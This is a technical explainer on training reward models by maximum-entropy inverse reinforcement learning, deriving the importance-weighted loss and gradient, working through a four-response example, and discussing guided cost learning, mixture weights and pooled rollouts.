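# Training a reward model on importance-weighted policy rollouts and expert rollouts

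## What the method does and the ideas it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of good behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives each piece of behaviour a number, and searches for behaviour that scores highly. Roboticists met the inverse problem early, because showing a robot arm how to place a dish in a rack is far easier than writing a formula for doing it well. The same problem now arises with language models. A team may have thousands of worked solutions from mathematicians or a stronger model, but no scores for them and no set of solutions labelled as bad. It still wants a scoring function, either to train its own model or to pick the best of several answers from that model.

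A *rollout* is one complete sampled sequence of actions. For a language model, the actions are tokens (words or fragments of words), and a rollout is one full response to a prompt. The *policy* is the model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. *Policy rollouts* come from the policy itself, and *expert rollouts* come from the person or stronger model it should imitate. The *reward model* is a trained function, usually a neural network, that gives a rollout τ a score r(τ). A *process reward model* scores each step or token of a response, and r(τ) is the sum of those scores.

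Each update to the reward model raises its scores for expert rollouts and lowers its scores for policy rollouts. The method weights each policy rollout to correct for how likely the policy was to generate it. The policy then trains on the updated scores and generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

### Why learn a reward instead of copying the expert

A simpler alternative is to skip the reward and train the policy to reproduce the expert rollouts token by token. Language-model engineers call this supervised fine-tuning, and roboticists call it behavioural cloning. It scales and is enough for many purposes, but the policy trains only on text that the expert wrote. When the policy later generates text on its own, every token it adds becomes part of the text it has to continue, so a small error can lead to a context that no expert rollout covers. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse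 Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes how such errors compound, especially in longer sequences.

If a policy has a 1 per cent chance at each token of straying from text like its training data, and never recovers, it has a 37 per cent chance of not having strayed after 100 tokens and about a 0.004 per cent chance after 1,000. Real models do recover, so this overstates the harm, but the problem is serious enough that Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) start from it in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward model can score whatever the policy writes, including where it strays, so the policy can learn from its own attempts.

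A reward learned from one task can also be reused in another. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a four-legged robot. Engineers recovered a reward for foot placement from expert demonstrations, and the robot's planner could use it to choose footsteps on different terrain.

Rewards can also be added together, unlike policies. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, give the example of expert models whose reasoning is long and redundant. A policy that copies such an expert also copies the redundant steps, but a developer who has recovered the reward can add a length penalty and train on the sum. They suggest similarly adding a second reward designed for questions the expert handles badly. They present both as possibilities. A more immediate advantage is that the method needs only rollouts from the expert, so the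 expert can be a human, for whom nobody can compute the probability of a given sentence.

The method's practical benefit is less settled. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 10 expert demonstrations on a simulated racetrack and recovered a reward whose best policy drove nearly as well as the expert. A simple copying method, which looked up what the expert had done in the nearest known situations, needed about 100 demonstrations. They caution that the two figures are not directly comparable. The set-up also favoured the learned reward, because it had only three features to weigh and the experimenters used the simulator's true dynamics to find the best policy under it. On language models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters, which are small by present standards, Wulfmeier and colleagues found that inverse methods matched or modestly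 beat fine-tuning and gave more varied output. Their main variant learns from expert text alone, without sampling from the policy, so its success is only indirect evidence for the weighted method.

### Why expert rollouts alone are not enough

A rollout's score carries information only by comparison with the scores of other rollouts. Training a network only to raise the scores of expert rollouts therefore fails, because the network can do this by adding a million to its output for every input. Requiring only that the expert's behaviour be optimal is also too weak. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere meets this requirement, since it makes every possible behaviour optimal.

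Training therefore needs a second set of rollouts, the *comparison sample*, whose scores it lowers while raising the expert's. Random strings of tokens would teach the reward model to distinguish prose from gibberish, which doesn't help it tell a sound proof from a flawed one. The policy's own rollouts are harder to distinguish from the expert's because they already resemble them in most respects.

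Even with a good comparison sample, the reward remains somewhat ambiguous. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that two rewards can both fit the expert's behaviour and still lead to different policies, perhaps only in situations the expert never entered. A policy may well enter those situations during training.

The method also has to set how much to lower the reward of each comparison rollout. A policy rollout as good as the expert's should have its reward lowered very little relative to the expert's, and one that is clearly not expert work needs little further lowering. The method sets these amounts using an assumption about how experts behave.

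### The maximum-entropy model

The *maximum-entropy model* is the assumption that the expert produces a rollout with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

p(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z

Here Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all possible rollouts. Dividing by it turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Take a prompt with only three possible responses, which score 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z is 11.11 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as probable, and five extra points make it about 148 times as probable. An expert of this kind usually picks the best response and sometimes a worse one. This is useful for modelling human experts because, as Gleave and Toyer note, people often fall short of the best possible action. A model that gave every mistake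 a probability of zero could not account for even one flawed demonstration.

Training looks for the reward under which the expert rollouts would have been most probable. For one expert rollout, the quantity to raise is the logarithm of its probability:

log p(τ) = r(τ) − log Z

The first term favours a high score for the expert rollout, and the second penalises high scores on any rollout. Suppose the expert's response is the one that scores 2 in the small example. Raising only that score to 3 increases its probability from 0.67 to 0.84. Raising all three scores by 1 multiplies Z and the numerator by the same factor, so the probability stays at 0.67. Adding a million to every score therefore no longer helps, and neither does setting every reward to zero, which would make the expert's response no more probable than any other.

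The name comes from the derivation by Ziebart and colleagues, who wanted to model the routes of taxi drivers. Many different probability distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average mileage on each type of road. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what those averages require. This distribution makes equally good routes equally probable, whereas a model that divides up probability at each junction in turn does not. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first road. The junction-by-junction model gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third because it compares whole routes. Comparing whole routes also means that Z takes a lot of computation.

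### Why nobody can add up Z for text

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, call the partition function the main computational challenge of the approach. For text, it is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens, and the reward model must score each one. The sum is different for every prompt, and it changes whenever training changes the reward.

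Road networks also contain an enormous number of routes, but Ziebart and colleagues could compute Z without listing them. They worked backwards from the destination. At each junction, they stored the sum of exp(reward) over all ways of continuing, which they calculated from the stored sums at the neighbouring junctions. All routes through a junction could reuse its stored sum, which kept the problem manageable on a map of Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 road segments. For speed, they still restricted the sum to a class of reasonably good routes.

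For text, working backwards still means visiting every sequence. The equivalent of a junction is the whole text so far, including the prompt, so two responses that differ in their third token never reach the same junction again and can't share any computation after that point.

Importance sampling needs the exact probability that the policy writes a particular response. This is easy to compute, even though summing over all responses is infeasible. The policy is a language model, so it normalises over only 100,000 tokens at each position, and the probability of a full response is the product of 1,000 of these token probabilities.

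### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates a total or an average from a sample drawn in the wrong proportions. Suppose a surveyor wants to know the daily water use of a town with 900 flats and 100 houses. Every flat uses 100 litres and every house uses 300, so the true total is 120,000 litres and the average is 120 litres per dwelling. The surveyor doesn't know these figures and tosses a coin before each visit, going to a random flat on heads and a random house on tails. The readings average about 200 litres, which is far too high, because houses make up about half the sample but only a tenth of the town's dwellings.

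Dividing each reading by the probability of choosing that dwelling corrects the bias. Any particular flat has a 1 in 1,800 chance of being chosen, and any particular house 1 in 200. A visit to a flat therefore counts as 100 × 1,800 = 180,000 litres, and a visit to a house as 300 × 200 = 60,000. Flats and houses are equally common in the sample, so these figures average 120,000 litres, the correct total. Dividing by the 1,000 dwellings gives 120 litres per dwelling.

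Z is a total of the same kind. Responses take the place of dwellings, exp(r(τ)) takes the place of the litres, and the *sampling distribution* q, from which the comparison rollouts come, takes the place of the coin:

Z = the average, over rollouts τ from q, of exp(r(τ)) / q(τ)

The fraction exp(r(τ)) / q(τ) is the *importance weight* of a rollout. We can estimate a sum with 10^5000 terms from the scores and probabilities of a few dozen rollouts from the policy.

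A single survey can give a poor estimate, even though the method is right on average over many surveys. If the surveyor uses a lopsided coin that selects a flat once in a hundred visits, each visit to a flat counts as 9 million litres. A survey of 100 visits then has a 37 per cent chance of including no flats, in which case the estimate is about 30,000 litres, a quarter of the true value. With two flats in the sample, the estimate is about 210,000 litres. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance.

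The best procedure would choose dwellings in proportion to their water use. Each reading divided by its probability would then equal exactly 120,000, the total, so one visit would be enough. But the surveyor would need to know the total to set these probabilities. Similarly, the ideal q for estimating Z is proportional to exp(r(τ)), which is the maximum-entropy model itself. Nobody can sample from that model directly, but a policy moves towards it when it trains on the current reward with some encouragement to keep its output varied. The policy being trained is therefore also a reasonable sampler for estimating Z.

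### From taxi routes to language models

Most of these ideas are old. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to fewer than 2,000 taxi trips, using the backward calculation to compute Z, and tested it on 7,403 others. Their predicted routes shared 79 per cent of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72 per cent for a model that chose the fastest route. Between 2011 and 2013 several groups replaced the exact sum with samples from distributions that did not adapt to the reward. Boularias and colleagues sampled from a uniform policy. Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, sampled close to the demonstrations. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, also sampled around the expert, without importance weights, but after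 each round they added the best rollout under the current estimate, so their sample was not strictly fixed. In 2016 Finn and colleagues introduced guided cost learning, which also learns the sampling distribution. Applications to language models came much later. In 2025 Fanconi and colleagues used an adversarial relative of the method to infer step-level rewards from expert reasoning, and in 2026 rePIRL applied the importance-weighted form to mathematics and coding problems.

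## Writing the weighted loss and seeing what the weights change

Training raises the log-probability r(τ) − log Z of each expert rollout. Optimisers minimise by convention, so the loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed, averaged over the N expert rollouts for a prompt:

L = log Z − (1/N) Σ r(τᵢ)

This is the *negative log-likelihood* of the expert rollouts. The second term needs only N scores from the reward model. To estimate log Z, take M comparison rollouts from the sampling distribution q and put their average importance weight, with wⱼ = exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ), in place of Z:

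L ≈ log[(1/M) Σ wⱼ] − (1/N) Σ r(τᵢ)

Finn and colleagues wrote this loss in terms of costs, while Wu and colleagues write it in terms of rewards. Computing it with 4 expert rollouts and 8 policy rollouts requires 12 passes through the reward model and the log-probabilities of the 8 policy rollouts. Each prompt requires a separate average.

For a robot, the probability of a rollout depends on physics as well as on the policy. Wu and colleagues write out the weight in full and show that the physical probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Gleave and Toyer warn that the maximum-entropy form is sound only if each action fully determines what happens next. In their counterexample, a shortcut leads half the time to the goal and half the time to a penalty of 100. The model can still favour the shortcut, because it treats the lucky outcome as something the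 agent can choose for a small deduction. In text generation, each action does fully determine the next state, which is the text so far plus the chosen token.

### The gradient

To train the reward model, we need the gradient of the loss, which measures how small changes in the network's parameters affect the loss. We write ∇r(τ) for the gradient of one rollout's score. The expert term contributes −(1/N) ∇r(τᵢ) for each expert rollout τᵢ.

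The other term is the logarithm of an average. The derivative of log S is the derivative of S divided by S. Each weight contains exp(r(τⱼ)), whose derivative is itself times ∇r(τⱼ), and q(τⱼ) is a constant as far as the reward model is concerned. The derivative of wⱼ is therefore wⱼ ∇r(τⱼ), the factors of 1/M cancel, and the whole gradient is:

∇L ≈ Σ (wⱼ / Σ wₖ) ∇r(τⱼ) − (1/N) Σ ∇r(τᵢ)

Training moves the parameters against this gradient. Each expert rollout pushes its score up with strength 1/N, and each comparison rollout pushes its score down with strength wⱼ / Σ wₖ, its *normalised weight*. The upward strengths sum to 1, and so do the downward strengths.

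Some code computes the normalised weights first and then uses the weighted sum of scores as the loss, as Wu and colleagues present their algorithm. This gives the right gradient only if the code treats the weights as constants. If it differentiates through them as well, the gradient includes an extra term that is not in the derivation.

Gleave and Toyer derive the same result from the exact gradient, in which the term that pushes reward down is an average of ∇r over rollouts from the maximum-entropy model. They rewrite that term as the average of w∇r over q divided by the average of w over q. The denominator estimates Z.

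### Four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A to D. The expert writes A half the time, while the policy prefers B. All rewards start at 0, and each response has its own freely adjustable score. (In a neural network, a push on one score also moves the scores of similar responses.)

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Policy probability | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
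| Raw weight at the start | 10 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Weighted update | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Unweighted update | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

In 1,000 policy rollouts, A appears about 100 times with a weight of 10, and B about 400 times with a weight of 2.5. A, B, C and D each have a total weight of about 1,000, so each receives a quarter of the downward push. This matches each response's probability under the current reward, which is 0.25 because the four rewards are equal. Subtracting 0.25 from each response's expert probability gives its weighted update.

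The unweighted version lowers the reward of every policy rollout by the same amount, 1/M, so its update is the expert probability minus the policy probability. B's reward now falls, but only because the policy writes B more often than the expert does. The expert still writes B 30 per cent of the time, more than an even share. C and D receive the same penalty, although the expert writes C three times as often as D.

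The weighted figures in the table hold for large samples. The normalised weight is a ratio of two estimates, so in small batches it is biased towards the unweighted answer. With a single comparison rollout, the normalised weight is always 1, so the correction disappears. Averaged over all possible batches, B's update is −0.10 with one comparison rollout, −0.03 with two and about +0.01 with four, and it approaches +0.05 as the number grows. Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting the LogQ Correction* that, for the equivalent estimate in recommender systems, the gradient converges to the exact one as the sample grows.

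### Where the rewards settle

A response's downward push, averaged over the policy, is its policy probability q times its weight exp(r)/q, divided by Z. The two q's cancel, and the update for each response is

p(τ) − exp(r(τ)) / Z

where p is the expert's probability. The update reaches zero only when exp(r)/Z equals p for every response, which means that r = log p plus a constant. No policy probability appears in that answer. A different policy would change how noisy the estimate is, but in the limit of a large sample the reward would settle in the same place, provided that the policy can produce every response the expert might write.

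In the example, the rewards settle at 1.00, 0.49, −0.20 and −1.30, and the exact loss falls from 1.39 to 1.14. These rewards are the only minimum, apart from adding a constant to all four, because log Z is a convex function of the rewards. This guarantee doesn't extend to a neural network's parameters, and a small network may be unable to represent log p. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) finds the same independence from the policy in a classifier version of the method, and suggests that it may make training considerably more stable.

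The unweighted loss is the policy's average reward minus the expert's. Its update, p − q, doesn't depend on r, so as long as the policy stays the same, every step makes the same change to the rewards. After 100 steps of the size in the table, the rewards are +40, −10, −15 and −15. Under the maximum-entropy model, the gap of 50 between A and B makes A about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable as B, although the expert writes A only 1.7 times as often as B.

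A developer can stop the growth by limiting the rewards, but the limit then determines the result. If rewards must stay between −1 and 1, A ends at 1 and the other three at −1, so B scores no higher than D. A penalty on squared rewards gives scores proportional to p − q, which still leaves C and D tied. Without such limits, the unweighted loss has a minimum only when the policy matches the expert, and then every reward function minimises it.

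Wu and colleagues describe the existing method PRIME as a simplified version of their own without the weights. PRIME trains a process reward model on whether the policy's own answers are correct. They write its objective as the expert's average of exp(r) minus the policy's average of exp(r). In the example, the first update under this objective is the unweighted update from the table, and A's reward then grows faster with every step. But PRIME's actual loss is a cross-entropy, whose gradient is bounded however large the scores become, so it can't be strictly equivalent to the objective they give.

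The policy writes B too often, so the unweighted update moves it closer to the expert by lowering B's reward. This may be enough if the only aim is imitation and the policy and reward change together in small steps. The unweighted reward causes problems when someone uses it for anything else, such as choosing between answers from another model or adding a length penalty. The score reflects how the expert differed from one particular policy at one stage of its training, so it is of little use for a different policy.

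### What happens to the weights as the policy improves

The two updates agree if the policy already writes each response with probability exp(r)/Z. At the start of the example, such a policy would write each response a quarter of the time, and subtracting its probabilities from the expert's would give the weighted update without any weights. The weights therefore correct for how far the policy lags behind the current reward. This saves a lot of computation because the estimate doesn't require a fully trained policy. Gleave and Toyer point out that a few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward update can be enough.

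Suppose the policy is trained to maximise its average reward plus its entropy, which is the average of −log q. The sum is the average of r − log q, which equals log w. The average of log w can't exceed the log of the average weight, log Z, and reaches it only when all the weights are equal. Every weight under a fully trained policy is therefore Z.

Wu and colleagues define and compute the importance weight as exp(r) divided by the policy's probability. As the policy improves, this weight approaches Z, not 1 as they write. The ratio that approaches 1 is in the first line of their derivation, which divides the normalised probability exp(r)/Z by the policy's probability. The difference doesn't affect their training, because dividing by the sum of the weights removes the factor of Z.

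In the example, Z is 5.46 once the rewards have settled. If the policy is still at its starting point, the raw weights of A to D are 27.3, 4.1, 2.7 and 1.4, and their average over policy rollouts is already 5.46. If the policy then learns to match the expert, all four weights become 5.46, and each normalised weight in a batch of eight rollouts is 1/8. Adding 3 to every reward would multiply the raw weights by about 20 but leave the normalised ones unchanged. A run can therefore converge without its raw weights ever approaching 1, so an engineer can't rely on that to detect convergence.

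The weights are equal only when reward and entropy have the same importance. If the entropy term counts half as much, the best policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. In the example, it would write A 68 per cent of the time and D less than 1 per cent, and D's weight would be ten times A's. Wu and colleagues use an entropy coefficient of 0.001 and also train the policy on a separate outcome reward, so there is no reason to expect their weights to become equal.

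### Dropping the weights in practice

Finn and colleagues report in the guided cost learning paper that Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2013) and Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) had suggested dropping the weights. In their equations, Aghasadeghi and Bretl estimated Z by summing exp(r) over their sampled trajectories without dividing by q, and they kept the logarithm. Unlike the unweighted loss above, this loss has a minimum for a fixed sampling distribution, but the minimum is in the wrong place.

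It lies at r = log(p/q) plus a constant. In the four-response example, the rewards are 1.80, −0.10, −0.50 and −1.20. The order is right, but the gap between A and B is 1.90 when it should be 0.51, again because the policy overproduces B. If q is uniform, dividing by it changes nothing and the advice is harmless. But a language model's probabilities vary widely across responses. Treating q as roughly constant may have seemed reasonable near the demonstrations, where both groups sampled.

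Finn and colleagues tested the advice on a problem with a known answer. They sampled 40 demonstrations from four probability distributions over the paths of a simulated point mass moving to the origin from different starting positions. They then trained a reward and a policy on these demonstrations and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's distribution over paths and the true one. This divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

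Finn and colleagues' method adds demonstrations to the comparison sample, so it needs a probability for each one. In the test, the divergence was 230.66, summed over 100 time steps, when the method used the true probabilities. It was 272.71 when the probabilities were estimated from the demonstrations, as they would have to be in any real application. Finn and colleagues describe the first result as very close to the true distribution, though it still amounts to 2.3 per time step. Estimating the probabilities increased the divergence by a modest 18 per cent, but a point mass with Gaussian paths is about the easiest case to test.

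Without weights, the policy's paths had roughly the right mean but far too much variance. Under the loss without 1/q, the reward settles at log(p/q), and a policy that maximises reward plus entropy moves towards probabilities proportional to p/q. The reward and the policy can both stop changing only if q is proportional to p/q, which makes q proportional to the square root of p. Taking the square root of a bell curve keeps its mean and doubles its variance. Finn and colleagues reused samples from earlier policies, so the factor of two needn't hold exactly in their test, but they found an error in the same direction.

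For the four responses, the same calculation gives a policy that writes A to D with probabilities 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. Like the expert, it writes A most often, but it writes D more than twice as often as the expert does. If D contains a subtle error, that matters a good deal. Still, the point-mass result is narrower than the paper's general claim that dropping the weights fails to recover good cost functions, because it comes from one toy problem. The comparison also removed the weights on demonstrations and policy samples together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

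Later robotics work hasn't settled the question. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) argue for giving each sampled trajectory its own weight. Righetti also co-wrote the 2013 paper. The weight is exp(r) for the sampled trajectory divided by exp(r) for the expert's, under the current reward. It makes plausible trajectories count for more, but it has no 1/q term, so it doesn't correct for how the trajectories were chosen. On three simulated obstacle courses, their method converged in 6, 2 and 2 iterations, while one of the two older methods they tested never learned to avoid the obstacles. They also changed how the algorithm samples trajectories, limits its steps and regularises the reward, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights.

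### The same correction in recommender systems

Training a recommender system to predict which item a user will choose next also requires a sum of exponentials, over a catalogue that may contain millions of items. Engineers commonly estimate the sum from the other items in the training batch. Popular items appear in batches more often, so without a correction, training penalises them too heavily, just as the unweighted update penalises B. The standard correction subtracts log q from each sampled item's score before taking the exponential, which is equivalent to dividing exp(r) by q. Khrylchenko and colleagues trace it to 2003 work by Bengio and Senécal, who wanted to avoid summing over a language model's whole vocabulary.

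Khrylchenko and colleagues measured the effect on data from a music-streaming service with more than 300 billion interactions. Without the correction, the model's top 1,000 suggestions included 31 per cent of the items a user played the next day, compared with 43 per cent with the standard correction.

Their public datasets are small enough to compute the full sum, which is impossible for text. On Steam, a dataset about video games, the share of held-out items in the top 20 was 9.5 per cent without the correction, 17.0 per cent with it and 18.6 per cent with the full sum. Sampling items uniformly, which needs no correction, gave 18.4 per cent. A uniform sample of only 256 items therefore did nearly as well as the full catalogue, so the drop without the correction came almost entirely from the uneven sampling. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the figures in the same order were 38.4,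 38.9, 39.1 and 38.9 per cent, so the weights made hardly any difference.

These systems sample items according to their popularity, which stays fixed while the model trains, whereas a policy changes in response to the reward. A policy's probabilities for whole responses also vary far more than the popularity of songs. The results are good evidence that uneven sampling can distort a learned score, but they don't show how large the distortion would be for a language model.

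### When a batch misses a good response

The minimum at log p also depends on the comparison sample containing the responses that appear in the expert rollouts. The policy in the example writes A only 10 per cent of the time, so a batch of eight policy rollouts has a 43 per cent chance of containing no A. In such a batch, the expert rollouts still push A's reward up, with no policy rollout of A to lower it. If training continued on that batch, A's reward could grow without limit, and the estimated loss would fall without limit too.

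The exact loss can't be negative for text, because it is the average of −log p and no response has a probability above 1. A negative estimate therefore means the sample has underestimated Z. Finn and colleagues found that the loss often became unbounded with small batches, so they added the expert rollouts to the comparison sample.

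## Adding expert rollouts to the comparison sample

With real text, a batch of policy rollouts almost never contains any response that the expert wrote, because two separately written responses of 1,000 tokens are practically never identical, even when they make the same argument. The loss then has no lower limit, and the proof takes two lines. Take an expert rollout that is missing from the comparison sample, and raise its reward by c while leaving all other rewards alone:

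- The estimate of log Z stays the same, because it has no term for that rollout.
- The expert's average reward rises by c/N, so the loss falls by c/N, however large c is.

A neural network can't change one score in isolation, but it can still drive the loss towards minus infinity if its average score for the expert rollouts is higher than its highest score for any comparison rollout. Multiplying the weights of its last layer by a constant multiplies that gap by the same constant, so the loss keeps falling as the constant grows. A crude difference between the two groups, such as a phrase that only the expert uses, is enough to create the gap.

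The remedy that Finn and colleagues adopted, adding the expert rollouts to the comparison sample, puts a floor under the loss. Let n be the size of the enlarged sample, N the number of expert rollouts in it, and d(τ) the density that divides exp(r(τ)) in each weight. Dropping the policy rollouts from the estimate of Z can only make it smaller, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. Therefore

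log[(1/n) Σ exp(r(τⱼ)) / d(τⱼ)] ≥ log(N/n) + (1/N) Σ r(τᵢ) − (1/N) Σ log d(τᵢ)

Subtracting the expert's average reward from both sides gives the loss on the left and removes every reward from the right:

L ≥ log(N/n) − (1/N) Σ log d(τᵢ)

For text, d is a probability, so its logarithm is never positive and the loss can't fall below log(N/n). With 4 expert rollouts and 8 policy rollouts, this lower bound is log(4/12), or −1.10. The proof requires the same expert rollouts in both halves of the loss. If an engineer adds different expert rollouts to the comparison sample, the rewards of the original ones can still rise without limit.

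The comparison sample serves only to estimate Z, and Z includes the expert's responses, so expert rollouts belong in the sample even though this pushes their reward down. Each expert rollout keeps its upward push of 1/N. Its downward push is small while its reward is low, and approaches 1 if its reward rises far above the rest, which stops it from rising further.

Even with a lower bound on the loss, repeated training on one batch can keep reducing the policy rollouts' rewards, although the reductions shrink as the gap between expert and policy rewards widens. For example, suppose one expert rollout and one policy rollout have equal densities, and training adjusts their rewards directly with a learning rate of 0.1. After 1,000 steps, the gap is 200 without the expert rollout in the comparison sample and about 5.3 with it. Fresh batches slow the widening further because new policy rollouts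 will sometimes resemble the expert's.

### Guided cost learning as a procedure

The guided cost learning algorithm alternates between the reward and the policy:

1. Draw a few rollouts from the current policy. The first policy is either random or a rough fit to the demonstrations, and the simulated experiments used five rollouts per round.
2. Add them to the pool of rollouts from all earlier rounds.
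3. Update the reward model many times. For each update, draw a small batch of demonstrations and a small batch from the pool, append the demonstrations to the pool batch, compute the weights and take one gradient step.
4. Update the policy on the newest rollouts only. The new policy should have a higher average reward plus entropy, but its KL divergence from the previous policy must stay below a limit ε.
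5. Return to the first step. At the end, keep both the reward model and the policy.

The limit in step 4 had a reason specific to robots. The algorithm approximated the robot's physics with a linear model fitted to recent rollouts, and such a model holds only near those rollouts. Finn and colleagues mention a second benefit that carries over to text: a policy that moves slowly can't overfit to a poor early reward. They adjusted ε by comparing the predicted improvement with the actual one. Because the reward changes between rounds, they measured both under the preceding reward. (Their appendix prints the policy step as maximising the cost, evidently a slip for minimising it.)

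Entropy matters for the sampling as well as for the final behaviour. Without the entropy term, the policy in the point-mass test found the right mean path, but its variance fell to zero. Such a policy repeats a single path, so its samples are nearly useless for estimating a sum over all paths.

In addition to the lower bound on the loss, the paper discouraged overfitting by penalizing abrupt changes in the slope of the reward from one time step to the next. Without this penalty, the simulated robot arm failed to insert a peg into its hole.

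### The mixture weight

Rollouts in the enlarged sample come from two sources, so dividing by the policy's probability q alone is now wrong. If half of them come from the expert, a rollout's chance of appearing is ½p + ½q, where p is the expert's probability. Since nobody knows p exactly, the method uses an estimate p̃, and the weight becomes

w(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / (½ p̃(τ) + ½ q(τ))

The denominator is the *mixture density*, and its formula is the same for expert and policy rollouts. Each coefficient of ½ is one source's share of the sample, so a batch of 4 expert and 8 policy rollouts needs ⅓ for the expert density and ⅔ for the policy density instead.

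Suppose training has reached the right rewards, r = log p, in the four-response example, so Z equals 1. The policy lags behind and writes A only 1 per cent of the time, with B, C and D at 44, 33 and 22 per cent. The expert writes A half the time, so without mixing A's weight is 0.5/0.01 = 50. A batch of 16 policy rollouts has an 85 per cent chance of containing no A, in which case the estimate of Z is about 0.5. If the batch contains one A, the estimate is about 3.6. With mixing, A's weight is 0.5/0.255 = 1.96, and the variance of a single weight falls from 24 to 0.34. Adding the expert rollouts but still dividing by the policy's probability q would be worse than leaving them out, because the estimate of Z would average 13 instead of 1.

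The weight of 1.96 is close to a ceiling. Set p̃ to the reward model's own density, exp(r)/Z, and divide the weight by Z:

w / Z = 2 / (1 + qZ / exp(r))

This is always below 2, however rarely the policy writes the response. For other mixtures, the upper bound is one divided by the expert's share, so it is 3 when a third of the sample comes from the expert. Finn and colleagues' paper on generative adversarial networks gives the mixture weight but not its upper bound, though statisticians had known the general result for years. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) recommended adding the target distribution to any importance sampler because this bounds the weights.

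Hesterberg's guarantee assumes real draws from the target distribution, which here is the reward model's, exp(r)/Z. The expert rollouts are draws from it only once the reward fits the expert. Until then, setting p̃ to the reward model's own density keeps the ceiling on the importance weights but biases the estimate of Z. Setting p̃ to the expert's true density removes the bias, but the ceiling no longer holds, because the reward model may give a high reward to a response that the expert and the policy both rarely write.

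### Keeping rollouts from earlier policies

The same formula extends to a pool built up over several rounds. If a share αₖ of the comparison sample comes from source k, with density qₖ, then

w(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Σ αₖ qₖ(τ)

The expert is one of the sources of the comparison sample. For the policies, Finn and colleagues take a plain average of the densities, which is right when every round contributes the same number of rollouts. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) gives the general version, which weights each source's density in proportion to the number of draws from it. The method goes back to computer graphics. Veach and Guibas drew light paths from several distributions, each suited to a different difficulty in the image, in *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering* (1995).

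A simpler scheme divides each rollout's weight by only the density that the policy that produced it assigns to it. This also gives the right total on average, but Owen notes that its variance is higher. For example, if the lagging policy writes an A, dividing by that policy's own probability gives a weight of 50. If half the pool comes from a later policy that writes A 40 per cent of the time, the pooled density is 0.205, and dividing by that gives a weight of 2.4.

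Reusing rollouts from earlier rounds takes more computation, because every policy has to score every rollout, including those from rounds before and after its own. Ten rounds of 1,000 rollouts need 100,000 scores instead of 10,000, and the engineer has to keep all ten versions of the policy. Roboticists accept this because each new rollout ties up a real machine. For a language model, scoring a finished response takes a single pass and is much faster than generating one, so keeping a few recent rounds may well be worthwhile, but storing many copies of a large model soon gets awkward.

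Pooling also has a statistical drawback. Each new policy trains on a reward learned from the earlier rollouts, so the density used to weight an old rollout depends partly on that rollout. Owen warns that this kind of feedback makes unbiased estimates hard to obtain. An alternative is to estimate Z separately from each round and average the results with weights proportional to the square root of the round number. If accuracy improves steadily over the rounds, at an unknown rate, the variance is at most 9/8 of the best possible by Owen's bound. The bound assumes that each round's estimate is unbiased, but a round with only policy rollouts can still miss responses.

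### Estimating the expert's density

The weak point of the mixture weight is p̃. To see how an error there affects the reward, set the upward push on a response equal to its downward push in a large, half-and-half sample. For a fixed p̃, the rewards settle where

exp(r) is proportional to p × (p̃ + q) / (p + q)

If p̃ = p, the fraction is 1 and the rewards are log p, as they should be. If the policy's probability of writing a response, q, is much larger than both p and p̃, q dominates the fraction and errors in p̃ hardly matter. But if the policy almost never writes the response, the expression reduces to p̃, the density estimate that the engineer supplied, and the reward is log p̃.

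Suppose p̃ is five times too low for A, at 0.1 instead of 0.5. The lagging policy corrects almost none of this error, and A's reward ends up 1.53 too low, which puts it below B's. The same fivefold error for B, which the policy writes often, lowers B's reward by only 0.39. Mixing therefore keeps the weights from becoming very large for responses the policy has yet to learn, but it doesn't provide a way to learn from the data how good those responses are.

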